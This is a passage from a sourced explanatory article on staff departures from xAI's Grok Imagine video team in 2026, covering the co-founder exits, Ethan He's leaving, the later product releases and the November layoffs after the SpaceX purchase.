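| By 28 March | Manuel Kroiss and Ross Nordeen | Co-founders | None known |
| By early June | Ethan He | Video and world models | Research he couldn't do at xAI |

### Whether the exits had a common cause

Patel left near the start of this run. The order of events rules out some of the simpler explanations that would cover both his departure and the rest.

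The purchase could have prompted Yang or Patel to leave only if they knew it was coming. Yang might have known, as a co-founder, but he gave his health as the reason. Patel had been an engineer there for less than a year, and by 30 January he had left and started something new. To leave because of the deal, he would have needed to hear about it, dislike it and find his next job before SpaceX made it public. That's possible, but nothing on record suggests it.

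Money is a better explanation for the founders' departures than for Patel's. The deal added little to the value of xAI's shares on paper, because SpaceX's price was only about 9 percent above the valuation of about $230 billion at which Tesla had invested in January. The bigger change was that xAI's staff, whose private shares had been hard to sell, now held shares in a company that planned to go public, perhaps as early as June. Once it was listed and any waiting period had ended, they could sell their shares easily.

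Whether that encourages people to stay or leave depends on how many of their shares they have already earned. If xAI followed the common four-year schedule, someone who joined in March 2023 would have earned almost three-quarters of a first grant by February 2026 and could leave with it. Patel would have left about four months before earning his first shares, so the merger would have given him a reason to stay.

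In November 2026, Zhang put $100 million of his own money into Epochal, a startup he founded with two other former xAI co-founders, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Three xAI Co-Founders Launch Epochal With $100 Million*. It is unclear how much of that money came from xAI shares.

Pressure over results is another possible cause. The Next Web reports that Ba resigned amid tension over demands to improve the performance of xAI's models, and Nolan mentions disputes about the pace of development and Musk's technical demands. In connection with these disputes, she names the coding and agent project Macrohard and the chatbot's "companions", animated characters that users talk to, but not video. Grok Imagine was doing well against its competitors in January, so Patel's team probably faced less of this pressure than others, even if it worked the same hours.

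The scandal over Grok's sexualized images affected the whole company and peaked in the weeks before Patel's post. None of the farewells quoted in the press mentions it.

Musk's own explanation, given at the company meeting on 11 February, was that some people suit the early stages of a company better than the later ones, according to *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), which cites the New York Times. This explanation would fit Patel quite well, since he arrived when there was no video team and left once its model was competitive. But it would also fit almost anyone who leaves a young company, and it suited Musk to present the losses as part of a plan.

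Some departures would have clustered anyway, so half a dozen farewell posts needn't have a shared cause. For illustration, a lab with 500 engineers that loses one in six each year would lose about seven in an average month, roughly the number Nolan counted among the researchers over a few weeks. But seven founders besides Musk were still at xAI on 8 February, and two of them announced their exits almost together, which is hard to attribute to chance.

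The timing is decent evidence that something at xAI was driving out its most senior people in February and March, but it is poor evidence about Patel's departure, because he was not senior and no one has reported that he was involved in their disputes.

### Imagine loses its leaders

At the same meeting, Musk divided xAI into four areas, which Bloomberg lists as the Grok chatbot and voice product, coding, the Imagine video product, and Macrohard, a project to build a software company run by AI agents. Twelve days after Patel's post, the video work he had joined as first hire ranked alongside the chatbot xAI was known for. Zhang was the co-founder in charge of image generation.

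The arrangement lasted a month. Zhang, who oversaw Grok Imagine, announced on 12 March that he had left. Bloomberg Law reported the next day that Liu, the engineer whom Zhang later credited with driving most of the product, had left too. Both departures came within six weeks of Patel's post.

On the day of Zhang's announcement, Musk said that xAI "was not built right first time around." His specific complaints were about xAI's coding tools rather than Zhang's work. He conceded that the tools couldn't compete with Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, The Next Web reported, and he was already hiring to fix them. Two Cursor employees had joined xAI. Musk also said that he and a colleague were reviewing old job applications to find good candidates xAI had rejected, and he apologized to them, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez.

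Macrohard was in worse shape than Imagine. Toby Pohlen, the co-founder Musk had put in charge of it, left within weeks of his appointment, and xAI reportedly paused the project. Musk replied to his farewell on 27 February, "Thanks for helping get xAI to where it is" (Finviz, *Elon Musk's xAI Loses Half Its Founders As Toby Pohlen Steps Down*, 2026). By mid-March, two of the four new areas had lost their leaders, and Musk had said a third was failing.

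The last two of the eleven co-founders Musk had recruited in 2023 left soon afterwards. Kroiss, who led pretraining (the first and most expensive stage of training a language model), told people in March that he was leaving. Nordeen, whom Business Insider had described as Musk's "right-hand operator", left on 27 March.

The Next Web concludes that xAI's problems were organizational, since the company had enough money and computers. This argument is reasonable but incomplete, because people can also leave a well-run company for better pay, and the same article reports that Meta had offered top researchers packages of up to $300 million over four years. Still, it is unlikely that all eleven left mainly for better pay, especially since several left to found companies and one was ill.

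The Information counted more than 50 researchers and engineers, besides the co-founders, who had left since the purchase. All the co-founders had also left by then, so the count dates from the end of March at the earliest. It isn't broken down by team, so it's unclear how many had worked on video. Patel isn't included because he left before the purchase.

### Ethan He's exit

Ethan He, Patel's colleague at both Nvidia and xAI, stayed at xAI longer than Patel did. He had left by early June 2026, but the exact date isn't public. He was probably still there at the end of January, because on the podcast he recalls how people on X reacted "when we first released" a video editing model, and xAI opened video editing to developers on 28 January.

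Patel's last job at xAI was to lead a small team working on a world model. The Financial Times's report that xAI had hired him for such work therefore proved right, though he spent most of his time there on ordinary video generation.

Patel wanted to do research on language models because he had changed his mind about his own field. He told Latent Space that video models had improved in the early days because diffusion got better. By 2026 he thought most of the improvement was coming from the language models attached to them, which interpret the request, plan the scenes and decide what to fix. The host swyx called this a "huge black pill" for people who had spent their careers on generating media. His co-host, Vibhu, found the view extreme and said that a good system needs both diffusion and language models.

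Ethan He wanted to work on several problems, including how language models handle long tasks. A model can take in only so much text at a time. When that space is, say, 80 percent full, the software around the model automatically condenses the older material, without any warning to the model. He would like models to track how full the space is and choose what to keep. He said video researchers have a similar problem because they keep trying to make longer clips.

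Swyx pointed out that giving up a large lab's computing power was a career risk. Ethan He answered that he had started in image recognition, gone to Facebook's AI lab after all the top PhD programs rejected him, and then worked on both language and video models at Nvidia. In his experience, the principles of training large models are mostly the same in each field, so switching is easier than people think.

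Ethan He praised his former colleagues throughout the interview, which shows that an engineer could leave the video team over the direction of the research without having fallen out with anybody. This is little evidence of Patel's own reasons, although the two men had done much the same work for two employers in a row.

### Version 1.5 and the video agent

The team kept releasing products after its founders left. Version 1.5 of Grok Imagine, which can turn a still image into a video with sound, was out by August 2026. It trails Seedance 2.0, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, by 80 points in Artificial Analysis' ranking of such videos, which means viewers would prefer the Grok video in about 39 percent of direct comparisons.

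The exits did not necessarily cause Grok Imagine's fall from first place to fourth since January. Rankings like these change every few months as competitors release new models, and fourth place is still respectable. Nobody outside the company can tell how 1.5 would have turned out if Zhang, Liu, Patel and Ethan He had stayed.

xAI also released a test version of a video agent, Grok Imagine Agent. This is a language model that uses the video generator as one of its tools, together with ordinary editing software. It can generate a series of shots, check them and join them into something longer than the generator could make in one go. Ethan He traced the need for it to a misunderstanding. When xAI first let people edit videos by typing a request, some of them asked it to make a clip one minute long, though the editing model could only do things like remove an object or change the style. To an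 agent, that would be a sensible request.

When the hosts tried the agent during the interview, it produced images and stitched them together with FFmpeg, a free video program. Vibhu had wanted a minute of video but got 36 seconds. Ethan He predicted that such agents would be a big hit by the end of 2026, once their videos were good enough for advertising and companies were willing to pay for them.

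In August, xAI returned to still images with Imagine Image 2.0. iClarified's *xAI Launches 'Imagine Image 2.0' With Advanced Editing Tools for Grok* (2026) describes more precise editing, automatic resizing and better text in images, available on the web and in the iPhone app. Three months later, most of the video team lost their jobs.

### The November layoffs

Around 60 people who worked on Grok Imagine, most of the team, were laid off within a week, according to people familiar with the situation cited in The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. SpaceX kept a few employees to run the product, which was still open to users but had an uncertain future without a dedicated team, according to two Chinese news items from 13 November 2026, 钛媒体's *报道称SpaceX裁撤Grok Imagine视频团队约60名员工，仅留少数人员维持产品* and 界面's *SpaceX AI据悉在Grok Imagine视频团队裁员60人*.

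Both Chinese items almost certainly go back to The Information, since they are short, attribute the news to an unnamed earlier report and give the same number. 界面, like The Information, says the layoffs happened in the past week, while 钛媒体 says the previous week. Both dates fall in the first half of November. SpaceX is not known to have commented publicly on the layoffs.

The team had grown since 2025, when, as Ethan He remembered it, "a few engineers" built version 0.9. If the 60 people were most of the team, it had fewer than 120 members, and probably not many more than 60, since only a few stayed. The 60 may include people who weren't engineers, such as designers or staff who prepared training data.

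The reason, according to both 界面 and 钛媒体, was that the company was prioritizing AI coding tools and an agent product called Grok Bot. That fits what Musk had done since March. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 15 August, and Pearl writes that the purpose was to catch up with OpenAI and especially Anthropic.

Computing power may also have been part of the reason. SpaceX rents out data center space to other AI companies, including Anthropic and Google. Musk seems to have mixed feelings about this, since he reportedly renamed a group chat of the company's AI engineers "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026). SpaceX could rent the GPUs its video team uses to a rival, and its coding team wants them too. No report gives this as the reason SpaceX chose the video team for cuts, but video models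 need a lot of computing power to train and run, and a free tool that makes tens of millions of clips a day is expensive to offer.

On 14 November, a day after the news of the layoffs, the Grok Imagine team announced that users could now create images and videos inside the Grok assistant, according to TecStudio's *Grok reúne criação de imagens e vídeos no mesmo assistente* (2026). This work had almost certainly begun before the layoffs, so it doesn't show that the remaining staff can develop the tool further. It may have been a way to save effort, if a feature of the assistant takes fewer people to maintain than a separate product.

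A few people can keep an existing model running for a long time, but training a new one is harder because it takes the data pipelines, captioning and constant experiments that Patel and Ethan He had worked on. Without a new team, Grok Imagine will probably fall further behind ByteDance and Google, unless SpaceX builds the next version on another company's model, as it did for images before Aurora.

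Patel, Zhang, Liu and Ethan He had all left before November, so the layoffs affected none of the four people the press had most often linked with building Grok Imagine. None of the four is known to have commented on them. Zhang had moved on to forecasting. On 24 November, he and his co-founders Zihang Dai and Manuel Kroiss launched Epochal, which aims to teach AI to predict the future. Its first product lets AI agents browse the web as it looked on a chosen past date, so they can practice forecasting without knowing what happened next. Faisal reports that its archive holds more than a trillion pages from over 30 years.

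### Where Patel went

Patel wrote in January that he had already begun a "new adventure" and would give details later. The press did not report any further details from him. No employer is known to have announced hiring him, and no startup is known to list him as a founder.

As of June 2026, his Hugging Face profile listed no employer, and the newest of its four papers was the one on Nvidia's NeMo software from March 2025. The lack of newer papers means little. The list omits his theory paper from December 2024, so it could be missing newer ones too, and many AI companies publish little about their work.

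The profile lists his interests as deep learning, computer vision and "physical AI". The last would suit a job in robotics, but it is also Nvidia's preferred term for the field, and Patel may have written the entry while he worked there.
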